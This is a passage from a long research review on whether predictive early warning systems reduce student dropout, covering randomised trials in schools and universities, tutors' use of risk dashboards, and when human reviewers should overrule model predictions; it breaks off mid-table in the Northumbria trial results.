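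After two school years, the researchers found no significant effect on absence from lessons, completion or grades. The system was no more effective for students who had been at risk before they arrived. This is disappointing for a routine that included an independent source of evidence. The trial was also unusually free of one common bias, because the schools were not enthusiastic volunteers. The interviews may still have been useful. Teachers in the other schools may have held similar conversations without the software, and a good diagnosis won't help much if the available support is weak.

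Diplomas Now, a US programme, combined an early warning system with whole-school reform. In a trial of 62 schools, it kept more middle-school students above the warning levels after two years, but the benefit was greater for students who had shown no earlier signs of risk. Education Week (2016) reports that in high schools it brought no improvement for the two-thirds of new ninth-graders who already had poor grades or other warning signs. William Corrin, one of the evaluators, wondered whether the support still did not match what those students needed.

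### Training with and without a list of names

A much larger trial in Guatemala comes closest to testing the prediction separately. Nearly 40% of the country's sixth-graders drop out before completing ninth grade, many of them between primary and secondary school. In *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman (2021) randomly divided 4,000 public primary schools into four groups of 1,000.

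Three of the four groups got a half-day training session for the principal and sixth-grade teacher, with a short guide and a letter from the education minister. The fourth group got nothing. In the training, staff practised explaining to students how much more people earn if they stay in school, and learned how to help families apply for scholarships. In two of the three trained groups, the principal also received a list of the sixth-graders most likely to drop out, and one of those two groups got monthly reminders as well.

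The list came from a statistical model that was fitted to ordinary school records and could identify 82% of future dropouts. The government had earlier asked principals and teachers to report students at risk, and they named fewer than 5% of those who later dropped out. This comparison probably understates how well staff could identify these students, because they had to do paperwork for each student they reported.

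| What schools received | Fall in dropout, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training and guide | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Training, guide and list | 1.1 | 0.1 to 2.1 |
| Training, guide, list and reminders | 1.3 | 0.3 to 2.3 |
| All three groups together | 1.3 | 0.5 to 2.1 |

The list may have helped a little overall, but it probably did not make the programme much more effective. Its extra effect was roughly −0.4 points, with an interval of about −1.4 to 0.6 based on the published standard errors. Trained staff seem to have found the right students without it. Among students at the highest predicted risk, dropout fell by an estimated 3.2 points with training alone and 3.6 points with the list.

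The list may still have changed which students got help. In schools without it, dropout fell by 3.2 points among boys and not at all among girls, while in schools with it, the estimated changes were about the same for both. Before the trial, staff had marked boys as at risk 50% more often than girls, although boys were 13% less likely to drop out. Haimovich and colleagues suggest that the list corrected this bias. Their evidence is only suggestive, but it illustrates how people reviewing predictions can make systematic mistakes too, and how a good prediction can reveal them.

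By chance, schools in the programme started with a higher dropout rate than the others (36% against 34%), so the researchers compared changes since the previous year. Using the same method, they found no difference between the groups in the year before the programme began, which supports the result.

### Assigned and actual use

Many Guatemalan schools did not get what the lottery had assigned them. About 81% of principals in the three programme groups said they had received the guide, but so did 32% of those who should have received nothing. Only 62% to 65% of the schools that were supposed to get a list reported getting one. Some staff missed the training, and some received the wrong envelope.

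The 1.3-point fall is the effect of assigning a school to the programme, whether or not it took part. To estimate the effect of taking part, researchers divide this figure by the difference the lottery made to participation:

effect of taking part = effect of assignment / (share taking part if assigned − share taking part if not)

With the figures above, the estimate is 1.3 / (0.81 − 0.32), or about 2.7 points. Haimovich and colleagues estimate 3.1 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.6) from the schools that answered the questionnaire. The result applies to schools that took part because of the lottery.

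The estimated effect of taking part also depends on how accurately principals remembered what they received. In the control group, 11% of principals reported receiving a list of at-risk students, although the researchers had made no lists for those schools. If the control principals who reported having the guide were also mistaken, the effect would be 1.3 / 0.81, or only about 1.6 points.

The programme cost $2.91 per student, or $1.85 without the one-off cost of designing it. At the lower figure, preventing one dropout cost about $140, in a country that spends over $530 a year on each primary pupil. The trial left out very small schools and areas with few secondary places, where a keen student may have no school to move on to. The programme had no clear effect in the smaller schools that took part, and teachers with several grades in one room said they had no time for it.

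Results from other countries also suggest that early warning systems help more where schools had been doing less to support weak students. Mathematica's *Do Early Warning Systems and Student Engagement Activities Reduce Dropout?* (2015) reports trials in 897 schools in Cambodia, India, Tajikistan and Timor-Leste. Dropout fell only in Cambodia, where it was 38.7% in schools that used an early warning system, 39.3% in schools that combined the system with computer classes, and 41.1% in control schools. Teachers in Cambodian control schools reported using about six of eight recommended practices, such as contacting the parents of weak students. In the other three countries the average was above seven, which left little room for improvement.

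### What the flag does at its cut-off

A school district can also estimate the effect of flags by comparing students just above and just below a cut-off, as Perdomo and colleagues did in Wisconsin. Yusuf Canbolat applied this method to records from 2020 to 2022 in a south-eastern US district with more than 80,000 students. *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024), a policy brief from CEEP, a research centre at Indiana University, reports that the early warning system reduced chronic absence by 1.3 percentage points, or 22%, among better-off students but had no significant effect on poorer students.

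The brief suggests that poorer students face obstacles such as ill health and unreliable transport. A team that investigates a flag might well find that a student has no way to get to school, but knowing this won't change the student's attendance unless the team can arrange a lift or a bus pass.

There is little US evidence on early warning systems. *Early warning systems for attendance*, a review by the Washington State Institute for Public Policy updated in March 2026, combines Canbolat's study with the Midwestern and Alabama trials. None of its four pooled effects is significant at the 5% level. It estimates costs of $162 and benefits of $64 per student, with a 20% chance that the benefits exceed the costs. The calculation counts only the benefits of better attendance, so it would miss any gain that came through better grades.

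Support can also fail even when the flags are accurate. *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment*, a 2026 working paper, describes a randomised trial of an established student-support programme with 2,528 students in two disadvantaged urban districts. The overall effect on graduation was small and not significant. Results varied between sites and over time, as did the way staff delivered the programme, which more accurate flags would not have changed.

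### When schools choose how much to use a system

Montana's early warning system is free and voluntary. It estimates each student's probability of dropping out from attendance, behaviour, grades, credits and changes of school. It flags a student as "at risk" above 15% and "extremely at risk" above 35%. *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) studied the system's use from 2012 until just before the pandemic.

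The study measured use by how often a school uploaded new data. Using the system at all was not significantly associated with graduation (0.4 percentage points, 95% interval about −0.2 to 1.0). In schools that uploaded data several times a year, students were 0.8 percentage points more likely to graduate (0.2 to 1.4). The estimates compare each school with itself in other years and allow for statewide trends, so permanent differences between schools, such as neighbourhood poverty, should not distort them much.

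Other changes that happen at the same time as the uploads can still bias the estimate. For example, a new principal might start uploading data every quarter and also hire two tutors. If graduation rates then rise, the rise will coincide with intensive use of the system, even if the tutors caused all of the increase. Random assignment deals with this problem because energetic principals are about equally likely to end up in either group. Clausen and colleagues therefore warn against reading their estimate as the effect of the system alone. The same caution applies to a finding from Alabama that attendance was better in schools whose coaches carried out more of the routine.

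Clausen and colleagues also found that students with a risk score were 3 percentage points more likely to graduate than similar students without one. This larger figure is even harder to interpret. Some schools scored only students they were worried about, which would make the system look less effective. Students who arrived after the last upload had no score, and because changing schools is a sign of risk, this would make the system look more effective.

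Interviews and a survey give some idea of what happened after the system flagged a student. In schools that uploaded data frequently, teachers and counsellors often saw the results and used them to follow students' progress. In other schools, usually only the principal and a counsellor saw the data. In the survey, 48% of schools using the system said they did not use its data in most decisions about preventing dropout, and 39% used no data at all when they intervened. Only 23% of the 154 people contacted replied, so these percentages are rough.

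Many principals also said that the "at risk" group contained a lot of false alarms, but that "extremely at risk" students almost certainly needed intensive support to graduate. They may be too confident about the second group. If the scores are calibrated, a student just above the 35% threshold has nearly a two-in-three chance of not dropping out, so a principal should talk to the student before, say, moving them to an alternative school.

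### How to test the human check

None of these trials shows whether investigating a flag before acting on it helps. The US and Norwegian trials compare a package of flags, meetings and support with schools' previous practice. Any part of the package could be responsible for a benefit, and the package could fail even if investigation is useful, because the support that followed was poor or because staff never investigated. The Guatemalan trial varied the list separately, but all its programme schools had the same training and none had to check a student's circumstances before offering help.

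A trial could separate the parts by randomly dividing schools into four groups with the same budget for support.

| | Standard support at once | Staff investigate, then choose support |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pick students without flags | A | B |
| Staff receive flags | C | D |

The difference between C and A measures the effect of flags when staff act on them at once. The difference between D and C measures what a human check adds after a flag. Comparing that with the difference between B and A would show whether the check is more useful with a prediction than without one. This design would need a great many schools, since even 1,000 per group in Guatemala were too few to estimate the effect of a list precisely.

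Randomising flagged students within schools would be a cheaper way to test only the check. Half would get the standard support immediately, and staff would investigate the other half's circumstances first. Suppose 40% of flagged students drop out after standard support and an investigation would reduce this to 35%. The trial would need about 1,470 students in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If schools flag 15% of their students, the participating schools would need about 20,000 students in total, roughly half the number in the EWIMS trial. This design would not suit students in immediate danger, who can't wait for an investigation.

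A conversation can encourage a student to stay even if the teacher learns nothing from it. Students in the first half should therefore have a conversation of similar length, but only after staff have decided what support to offer them. For the second half, staff should write down the support they would offer based on the flag alone, and then the support they choose after investigating. If the two plans are nearly always the same, any benefit probably comes from the attention students receive rather than from changes to their support.

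## University tutors and advisers who are given predictions

Universities often send a prediction to one tutor or adviser, who deals with it alone, without the team meetings that schools hold. This makes it easier to see what a single human reviewer adds. The longest record comes from the Open University, a British distance-learning university with about 170,000 students.

### Weekly predictions at the Open University

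The university's system, OU Analyse, predicts every week whether each student will submit the next assignment. It uses the student's age, gender, region and previous education, and records of what the student has opened on the course website. The system trains four statistical models on data from the previous year's run of the same course, and predicts a missed assignment when at least three of them do.

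Tutors see the result as a traffic light on a dashboard, which *Are We Living in LA (P)LA Land?* (Olney, Walker and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. Red marks students predicted not to submit, amber those likely not to, and green those predicted to submit. The dashboard also shows each student's weekly clicks and past marks, which are records rather than predictions.

Predictions of whether a student will submit the next assignment are convenient for tutors to review, because tutors learn within weeks whether a prediction was right, whereas a Wisconsin counsellor had to wait years to check a dropout score. But submission is a narrow outcome, since a student can submit every assignment and still fail.

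The university gave more tutors access over four years. Olney and colleagues report how many opened the dashboard at least once.

| Year | Tutors with access | Tutors who opened it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 58 | 52 | 90% |
| 2016–17 | 706 | 234 | 33% |
| 2017–18 | 300 | 171 | 57% |
| 2018–19 | 3,491 | 1,159 | 33% |

The first group of tutors was small and probably keen, but once thousands had access, two-thirds never looked at the dashboard. *The scalable implementation of predictive learning analytics at a distance learning university* (2020) links uptake to support from faculties, tutors who championed the system, evidence that it worked, digital skills and beliefs about online teaching. *Moving Forwards with Learning Analytics* (Whitelock, 2024) reports that the dashboard covered 86% of students by 2024, but that figure doesn't measure how many tutors used it.

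### What tutors did with the predictions

Olney and colleagues interviewed 30 science and technology tutors who had access to the dashboard in 2017–18. Twenty-one had opened it to check something they already suspected, for example after a worrying email or a missed tutorial. Only seven said that a red light had prompted them to act, or would do so if they knew nothing to contradict it. They would usually phone or email the student. Only one could describe a specific case in which the system had revealed an unknown problem and, in the tutor's opinion, kept the student on the course.

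Most of the 30 tutors preferred the click records to the predictions. Twenty-five criticised the predictions, often because students marked green had failed to submit or students marked red had submitted. The other five were more positive. Nineteen thought the dashboard had helped them support students a little, and 11 thought it had not helped at all. These are impressions, and a tutor with a small group may remember two bad predictions better than 15 good ones. Some red predictions that looked wrong may also have been right when they appeared, if the tutor's phone call then persuaded the student to submit.

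Tutors used the dashboard most in the early weeks. Across ten courses, weekly visits totalled 765 in the first 11 weeks, 384 in the next block and 205 after that. Tutors initially wanted to get to know their groups, and many later returned to their own spreadsheets. Earlier research at the university attributed low use to tutors' contracts, lack of time and resistance to the technology. Olney and colleagues object that this assumes the tool is useful. They suggest tutors may have stopped looking because they seldom learned anything new from the dashboard. The interviewees were volunteers, so other tutors may well have used it less.

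Checking a suspicion against the click records is sensible if the suspicion came from another source, such as an email. The records are a much weaker check on a red light because the prediction already uses the student's clicks, so a tutor who sees red and then finds few clicks has mostly looked at the same evidence twice.

### Did the students of frequent users do better?

In several comparisons, students whose tutors used predictions did better. Whitelock describes a study of 59 tutors and 1,325 students on nine first-year courses. The best predictors of whether a student completed and passed were the student's best previous score and the tutor's use of the OU Analyse dashboard. Half of the tutors opened the dashboard in no more than about 13% of weeks, so a few heavy users may have produced much of the association.

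In *Empowering online teachers through predictive learning analytics* (2019), Herodotou, Hlosta and colleagues studied 559 tutors, 189 of whom had access to predictions, and more than 14,000 students on 15 courses. The benefit was clearest among tutors who looked at the predictions in 10% to 40% of weeks and contacted flagged students. After adjustment for earlier performance, their students did significantly better than those they had taught the year before, when nobody had the predictions.

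Comparing tutors with themselves is an improvement because it removes lasting differences between them, such as how readily they phone struggling students. But tutors still chose how much to look at the predictions. As with the Montana schools, the comparison also cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the same year, such as an easier assignment or a tutor giving up another job and having more time for all their students.

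It is also odd that moderate users did best, because if looking at predictions helps, the heaviest users should do at least as well. The heaviest users may have checked so often because their students were in trouble, which would hide a benefit. Low use may also be a result of dropout, since a tutor whose weakest students have already left has fewer people to look up. That would exaggerate any benefit.

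Whitelock also reports that 62% of Black and minority ethnic students passed in a group with the dashboard, compared with 52% of similar students without it. Ten points would be a large gain, but the research covered three courses with about 1,500 students of all backgrounds. A larger trial that gave the dashboard to randomly chosen tutors would provide much better evidence.

### The retention claim for Course Signals

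Purdue University in the United States ran one of the best-known early warning systems, Course Signals. Howard, Meehan and Parnell (2017), in *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level*, explain that it showed students a traffic light indicating their chance of succeeding in a course. Lecturers could also email or text students, arrange a meeting or refer them to an adviser. Purdue's researchers reported that students with the system asked for help earlier and got more Bs and Cs and fewer Ds and Fs than students without it.

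The university also claimed that students who took more Course Signals courses were more likely to stay. Mike Caulfield and Alfred Essa, two specialists in educational technology, objected that the causation could run the other way. Students who stay longer take more courses, so they have more chances to take one that uses the system.

An invented example shows how large the illusion can be. A university has 1,000 new students. Each year, half of those enrolled happen to take one Course Signals course, and the software has no effect. After the first year, 200 students leave.

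| Course Signals courses over two years | Left after year one | Stayed | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 67% |
| One | 100 | 400 | 80% |
| Two | 0 | 200 | 100% |

Students must stay enrolled to take a second Course Signals course, so taking two appears to guarantee that a student stays. Counting only courses taken before anyone could leave corrects this. Of the 500 students who took a Course Signals course in the first year, 400 stayed, as did 400 of the 500 who didn't take one.

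This objection does not apply to the results for grades within a course, which may still be right. Outsiders had little chance of checking the predictions because Purdue's algorithm was proprietary and unpublished, as *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) points out. Lecturers did not necessarily know how to respond to a warning, either. Olney and colleagues cite interviews with eight lecturers, none of whom felt confident about when to send feedback or how much of it should be positive.

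### Accurate predictions, no fewer dropouts

Random assignment keeps keen tutors and students who stay longer from distorting the results. Plak and colleagues used it at a large Dutch university, where student counsellors received risk information about individual first-year students. *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (2022) reports that the system accurately predicted which students were at risk, but that counselling with its help did not reduce dropout or improve academic performance.

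The researchers suggest that counsellors may need feedback they can act on and recommended ways of counselling. This is plausible, since a counsellor can use a score to decide whom to call but not how to help. Counsellors may also have already known that most of these students were struggling, as the Open University's tutors often did. In either case, better predictions alone would probably have changed little.

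Trials like this are hard to design. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), education researchers tend to randomise students or classes even when the tool is meant to change what teachers or counsellors decide. A counsellor may then apply what she learns from the scores to all her students, including those in the control group. Trials of school teams avoid this problem by randomising whole schools. In one of the paper's simulations, moving the flagging threshold changed how much the tool improved decisions, so a result obtained with ten flags per counsellor may not hold with 50.

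### An Australian trial that lacked the data it needed

Staff at Curtin University in Perth had noticed that new commerce students who rarely opened a course website in the first three weeks often went on to fail. In 2024 they tried to extend their support for such students to the second and third years. *Post-trial review report* (Ho, Carson and colleagues, 2026) frankly describes what went wrong.

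In the second semester, the team flagged students who had clicked fewer than 15 times in three weeks, had failed a course before, were repeating one, or had a conditional academic status. Of 1,800 students, 901 were flagged. The team divided them at random into a group with no extra support and three groups with light, medium or intensive support. A missed or failed assignment was supposed to trigger further help.

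The pass rate was 89% without the support, 90% with the light and medium versions, and 91% with the intensive one. None of the differences was statistically significant. The trial had about 225 students in each group. With one result per student, it would have needed about 3,500 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 89% to 91%.

The final figures also left out students who withdrew. If the messages led some weak students to withdraw early, the pass rate among those who remained would rise even if nobody had learned more. Withdrawing early can be a good outcome because it avoids the fee, but the team could not count withdrawals reliably. Times Higher Education's *Beyond saving* (2025) reports that in a separate Curtin trial, reminding first-year students that they could save money by withdrawing made no difference to those at greatest risk.

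Much of the planned support could not start because only 57 of 313 assessments had final marks by week 10, the last week in which students could withdraw. Howard and colleagues got marks much sooner from a first-year statistics course at University College Dublin, where a computer marked students' weekly exercises immediately. By week six of 12, a model could predict final marks to within about 6.5 percentage points on average. A university that wants early warnings may therefore have to change its assessments before it buys software.

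The flags were also weak predictors. In the unsupported group, 11% of students failed, compared with a faculty average of about 6%, so the criteria did pick out a group at higher risk. But if failing is the outcome, about nine in ten of the flags were false alarms. When the team checked older records, low early activity did not reliably predict results for second- and third-year students. Ho and colleagues suggest that experienced students often put off using the website until later in the semester, and that clicks don't record what they do in class.

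Checking the records would have helped here, even without a conversation. An audit of a random sample found wrong academic statuses in the course system, and the team stopped using that data to flag students. Some students had also handed in a "missing" assignment before the message about it arrived. Someone who opened the current record just before sending the message would have seen that the assignment was in.

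### Do people or models predict better?

Models often predict more accurately than people do. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2024) used Danish university admissions records to predict which applicants would later drop out. Machine-learning models gave more precise and fairer predictions than school grades or human judgement. Advanced models did better than simple ones, but the difference was small compared with the gain from using any model at all. A university could therefore choose a simpler model that staff can understand and lose only a small part of the benefit.

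Admissions staff, however, are judging people who have not yet begun the course, while a tutor in week eight may have marked two of a student's essays and heard about a sick parent. A tutor who is less accurate than a model on average may still know something decisive about a particular student, so comparing their average accuracy is not enough to decide whether the tutor should be able to overrule the model.

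### When tutors overrule good advice

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested how people use a model's advice on a different teaching task. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had already decided the right answers. In most rounds, participants also saw judgements from GPT-4, an older language model. The researchers arranged for these judgements to be right in 16 of every 20 cases.

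The last column of the table shows the published results. The other two percentages in each row follow from those results and from how often participants were wrong when the AI was wrong.

| Group | Advice | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | None | 75% | 48% | 70% |
| Tutors | AI's answer | 79% | 34% | 70% |
| Recruited online | None | 78% | 46% | 71% |
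| Recruited online | AI's answer | 87% | 25% | 74% |

Anyone who copied the AI every time would have scored 80%. The tutors followed its correct advice less often than the other group did, and so gained almost nothing overall. They were somewhat better at rejecting its wrong advice, but the AI was wrong too rarely for this to compensate. On the difficult cases where it was wrong, tutors were right about half the time on their own, but only a third of the time after seeing its answer. The same tutors who ignored correct advice therefore also showed automation bias.

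Chen and colleagues sometimes added a written reason for the AI's answer or highlighted the words it had relied on. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both slowed people down, to roughly 10 to 13 seconds per case instead of six or seven. Written reasons made participants more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. A persuasive paragraph beside a red light could also make a tutor more likely to accept the prediction, and the tutor might then stop looking for other evidence.

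The tutors and the AI in the experiment judged the same few sentences, so they could disagree only by reading the same evidence differently. The tutors were also young, with an average age of 22, and rated praise instead of estimating risk. The result is a good reason to distrust overrides based on a general feeling about the case, but it is much less relevant when a tutor has recently spoken to the student.

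### Private knowledge and stereotypes

The difference matters because only new information can improve a well-calibrated score. Suppose a red light means a 40% risk of missing the assignment, and the student has told the tutor that she is working from a printed book. Suppose further that 50% of red-light students who go on to submit have told their tutor something like this, but only 10% of those who don't. Her risk is then

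(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.04 / 0.34,

or about 12%. The tutor has good reason to leave her alone for now. One Open University tutor gave almost exactly this explanation for doubting some predictions on a maths course, where students can do much of the work offline.

Now suppose the tutor dismisses a red light because the student is 45 and, in the tutor's experience, mature students cope. The model already uses age. If its scores are calibrated for older students, a 45-year-old with a red light still has a 40% risk, and the student misses a phone call because the tutor counted age twice. If older students submit more often than their scores imply, the university should correct the model for all of them rather than rely on individual tutors to adjust for it.

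Tutors may not notice that they are doing this. In Guatemala, as the previous section described, staff marked boys as at risk more often than girls, although boys were less likely to drop out. Asking tutors for a reason helps separate the two kinds of override. A colleague could check "She emailed on Tuesday to say she is working offline" but not "she is the type who manages".

### Does the label lower expectations?

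A tutor might also accept the prediction too readily and give up on the student. *Lost in Translation* (2022) reports interviews with experts on machine learning in education, five of whom raised the problem of turning risk predictions into help. One feared that a teacher who saw a low chance of graduating "might allocate more of their limited time to other students". *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* describes the same danger as a self-fulfilling prophecy and recommends showing staff opportunities to support students instead of labels that focus on their deficits.

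These worries are reasonable, but they are not based on measurements. In Wisconsin, the estimated effect of a high-risk label on graduation was positive, though too uncertain to rule out slight harm. An experiment could test expectations more directly by giving advisers the same student records with a randomly chosen red or green flag, and asking what mark they expect and what help they would offer. If advisers expected less of students flagged red but offered them more help, the students could still benefit.

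There is better evidence that students dislike being labelled at risk. In the first semester at Curtin, many objected to being called "academically at-risk", and this discouraged them from taking part. Staff then used more positive language, and Ho and colleagues say the response improved greatly. The team had also stopped asking for consent by phone and begun to include everyone who did not opt out, so the higher participation cannot be attributed to the wording alone. The wording is easy to change, though, and a tutor can offer help without mentioning a risk category.

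### What a reviewer needs

Tutors first need time to act on predictions. Of the 30 Open University tutors, 25 taught at least two courses, and tutors often had other jobs as well. A tutor can read a traffic-light prediction in seconds, but may need several calls to find out why a student has gone quiet. The trial at Curtin took the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff to run, and much of that work was extracting and cleaning data. If a university pays for predictions but not for the hours to follow them up, most tutors will probably work as they did before.

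A reviewer also needs evidence that the model has not already used. For an online tutor, this is usually a message, a call or a piece of the student's writing. It helps to write down a first impression of the student before looking at the prediction, since people who have seen a wrong answer find it harder to reach the right one. Tutors with small groups could do this for every student in a few minutes.

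Reviewers need the authority to act on students who were not flagged as well as to dismiss flags. Open University tutors could ignore a red light, and they could also contact a student marked green or refer one to a support team. A reviewer who may only approve or cancel flags can reduce false alarms but cannot help students the prediction missed.

Tutors also need to find out whether they were right. Suppose 40% of students with red lights normally miss the assignment, and tutors dismiss 50 of 150 red lights. If 20 of those 50 students miss it, the tutors did no better than chance. If only five do, the tutors evidently had information the model lacked. Students whose red lights were dismissed received no extra help, so their results are fairly clear evidence of what happens without it. The university can also compare these results for men and women, or for older and younger students. If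 tutors dismiss correct red lights much more often for one group, they may be relying on a stereotype.

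## Five British trials of contacting flagged students

Open University tutors decided whether to contact a student. Other British universities contact flagged students by a standard routine, with an email, an app notice or a call from a central team. TASO, an English centre for evidence on higher education, has commissioned five randomised trials of such contact. The first two, at Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam, tested phone calls. The other three, published in March 2026, tested emails and app notices at East Anglia, Staffordshire and Northumbria.

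### Phoning students or offering a call

Nottingham Trent's software raises an alert when a first-year student has no recorded activity for 10 days in a row during term, or 14 days for students in later years. The university's systems record logins, attendance, submitted work, library loans and entry to buildings. The university already phoned students who triggered an alert, and in autumn 2022 it tested whether phoning all of them was worthwhile.

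In TASO's *Learning analytics Randomised controlled trials (Nottingham Trent University)* (2023), students in the first group who triggered an alert got an email telling them to expect a support call within 24 hours. A central team then made up to two attempts to phone them, unless they opted out. Students in the second group got an email inviting them to ask for a call. The software also told each student's personal tutor that the student would be contacted in two days, and the tutor could cancel the contact. A few tutors did, for example because the student was on a break from study. This check took the tutor only a moment and could prevent a pointless call.

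The main outcome was a daily engagement rating from 1 to 5, calculated from the same kinds of records as the alerts. Students in the automatic-call group did no better over the next 10 days or in the first four weeks of the following term. The estimated effects were zero or slightly negative, and none was statistically significant.

The later comparison is harder to interpret, because the university automatically phoned any student in the email group who triggered a second alert. In November, 65 students in the first group (6%) and 105 in the second (9%) also received the wrong kind of contact because of an administrative error. Both problems made the groups more alike, which could have hidden a small benefit. Still, a university that is short of callers probably loses little by phoning only the students who ask. The trial can't show whether either kind of contact helped, because the university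 contacted both groups.

TASO reports that a central team of advisers at Sheffield Hallam checked students' engagement in weeks 5 and 8 of the autumn term. In one group, students with a red flag in week 4 or week 7 received an email listing the support available. Checking at fixed points makes the advisers' workload predictable, but a student who stops attending in week 1 may hear nothing from the team until week 5. At Nottingham Trent, a first-year who disappeared completely would trigger an alert after 10 days.

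### A shorter email

The University of East Anglia was concerned that students weren't reading its standard support email of about 700 words. It randomly divided 3,631 full-time undergraduates into two groups. Anyone who had attended less than 60% of classes in the first five weeks got an email in week 7. In one group, 613 students received a new version of about 100 words, while 600 in the other received the standard one.

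TASO's *Improving student wellbeing using analytics* (2026), which summarises the three later trials, reports that 28% of students sent the short email clicked a link to confirm they had read it, compared with 8% of those sent the long one. The difference is about 21 percentage points (95% interval 17 to 25, calculated from the counts). But the shorter email made no difference to students' later attendance or to how often they logged in to the university's online learning site.

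Every flagged student got an email, so this result doesn't show that emails have no effect. Both versions may have helped equally, or neither may have helped. The university could learn more from its existing records by comparing students just under 60% attendance, who got an email, with those just over, who didn't. Perdomo and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with Wisconsin's risk labels.

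The interviews give some idea of why a student might read the email and do nothing. One student already knew about the services and was not in distress. Another had once spoken to a wellbeing adviser, but the real problem was a long-term struggle with academic work. A third comment was that after missing the first two weeks, "you start to feel like you can't attend anymore". An email in week 7 comes far too late for that student. The researchers interviewed only two students, so the interviews can't show how common these reasons are.

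### Notices on a phone

The University of Staffordshire sent notices through Beacon, the app its students already use to check timetables and record attendance. The trial covered 2,277 full-time first-year students. The university randomly assigned 1,140 of them to receive a notice if their attendance fell below 60% over two weeks, and checked attendance three times in autumn 2024. The notice pointed students to their own engagement data and to help with wellbeing, money, study skills and careers. The control group got no notices, so this trial could test whether a message is better than none.

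In TASO's *Analytics for Wellbeing Trials (University of Staffordshire)* (2026), 660 students fell below the threshold at least once during the term, 327 in the notice group and 333 in the control group. Attendance was 1.8 percentage points higher in the notice group (95% interval −3.6 to 7.1), and students in that group logged in to the learning site 0.16 more times over two weeks (−0.49 to 0.81). They were about 1 point less likely to attend a support appointment (−3 to 0). None of these differences was significant. The trial was too small to reliably detect a rise in attendance of less than about 6 points, but a university might be very pleased with a 3-point rise from a free message.

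One result was significant. Students in the notice group were 5 percentage points more likely (1 to 9) to reach the stage at which the university contacts students about persistent disengagement. That stage is for students with under 10% attendance and no logins. The finding may be due to chance, because the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, but it is still a reason not to assume that a friendly message is harmless.

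The university also mistakenly left students who had fallen below 60% for the first time out of the second round of notices. TASO puts the number affected at 158, but its other figures imply about 70, since only 136 students across both groups first fell below the threshold at that point. Some of the affected students never got a notice, which would make the notices look less effective than they were.

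The nine students who agreed to an interview, five of them from the notice group, mostly liked the message. One said it "made me want to attend lessons more". Several found the app's display of their attendance confusing, and some said they would pay more attention to an email from a lecturer. A member of staff remembered one student who was embarrassed about not attending and another who was angry at being watched. The researchers had first invited 180 students and only five volunteered, so the interviews probably over-represent students who respond to messages.

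### Two flags for different students

Northumbria University's trial is the most informative of the five because it flagged students in two ways. At enrolment, students filled in the WHO-5, a questionnaire with five statements about how they had felt over the previous two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the university treated a score below 50 as low wellbeing. An analytics system also used attendance, logins, submissions, grades and building access to estimate each student's chance of still being on their course the following year. The university treated an estimate below 75% in the fourth teaching week as a sign of risk.

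TASO's *Analytics for Wellbeing Trials (Northumbria University, Newcastle)* (2026) gives both results for all 13,122 students in the trial.

| | Low wellbeing in survey | Not low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by analytics | 261 | 1,007 | 1,268 |
| Not flagged by analytics | 1,825 | 10,029 | 11,854 |
| Total | 2,086 | 11,036 | 13,122 |

The two methods flagged 3,093 students in total, of whom 261 (8%) were on both lists. This percentage slightly exaggerates how much the two lists differed, because the survey flagged many more students than the analytics did. Even if all 1,268 students flagged by the analytics had been among the 2,086 who reported low wellbeing, the overlap would have been 61%.

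If the two flags were unrelated, about 202 students would have had both by chance (2,086 × 1,268 / 13,122). In fact 261 did, which is too many to be chance, so students with low engagement are somewhat more likely to have low wellbeing. But the link is very weak. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement used for classroom observers, is only about 0.04.

Analytics alone would have found 261 of the 2,086 Northumbria students with low wellbeing, a sensitivity of 13%. Precision would have been 21%, so a counsellor who phoned 100 flagged students would have reached about 21 with low wellbeing, compared with about 16 if the 100 had been picked at random. That is a very small gain from a system that tracks students' logins, grades and building passes. As in reading screening, a second check on the flagged students would not help those the first step missed, here 1,825 students with low wellbeing.

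The choice of method also affects which groups get help. The survey flagged 19% of women and 12% of men, while the analytics flagged 9% of women and 11% of men. The survey flagged 18% of White students and 12% of students from minority ethnic backgrounds, compared with 9% and 11% for the analytics.

Timing may explain part of the mismatch. Students took the survey between four and twelve weeks before the emails went out, and someone who was cheerful at enrolment may have been miserable by late October. Repeating the survey in week 4 would show how much this matters. Timing seems unlikely to explain such a weak link completely.

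### What the overlap can't show

The analytics score and the survey can give different results for the same student and both be accurate. The score is meant to predict whether a student will continue. It could correctly predict that a happy student will leave for a job, or that a depressed student who attends every class will stay.

The predictions and the survey need separate tests. The university could test the predictions on the control group, which contained 411 students whose predicted chance of continuing was below 75%. None of them got an email from the trial. If the predictions are well calibrated, more than a quarter of these students should have left by the following year. To test the survey, the university could offer a random sample of students with high and low scores a longer conversation with a trained adviser, and see how often the adviser agreed with the survey score.

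### Did Northumbria's emails work?

The university randomly divided the students into a survey group, an analytics group and a control group of 4,388 who received nothing. It sent targeted emails to the 692 students in the survey group with low wellbeing scores and the 421 students in the analytics group with low predicted chances. These emails recommended either one-to-one counselling or SilverCloud, an online self-help programme, chosen at random. Everyone else in these two groups got a general email about support.

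The researchers based their main analysis on the 6,001 students at highest risk on either measure, since most of the others could never have been flagged. The table shows how each group differed from the control group, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Outcome | Survey group | Analytics group |
|---|---|---|
| Sought counselling or self-help | 0.4 (−1.0 to 1.9) | −0.4 (−1.8 to 1.1) |
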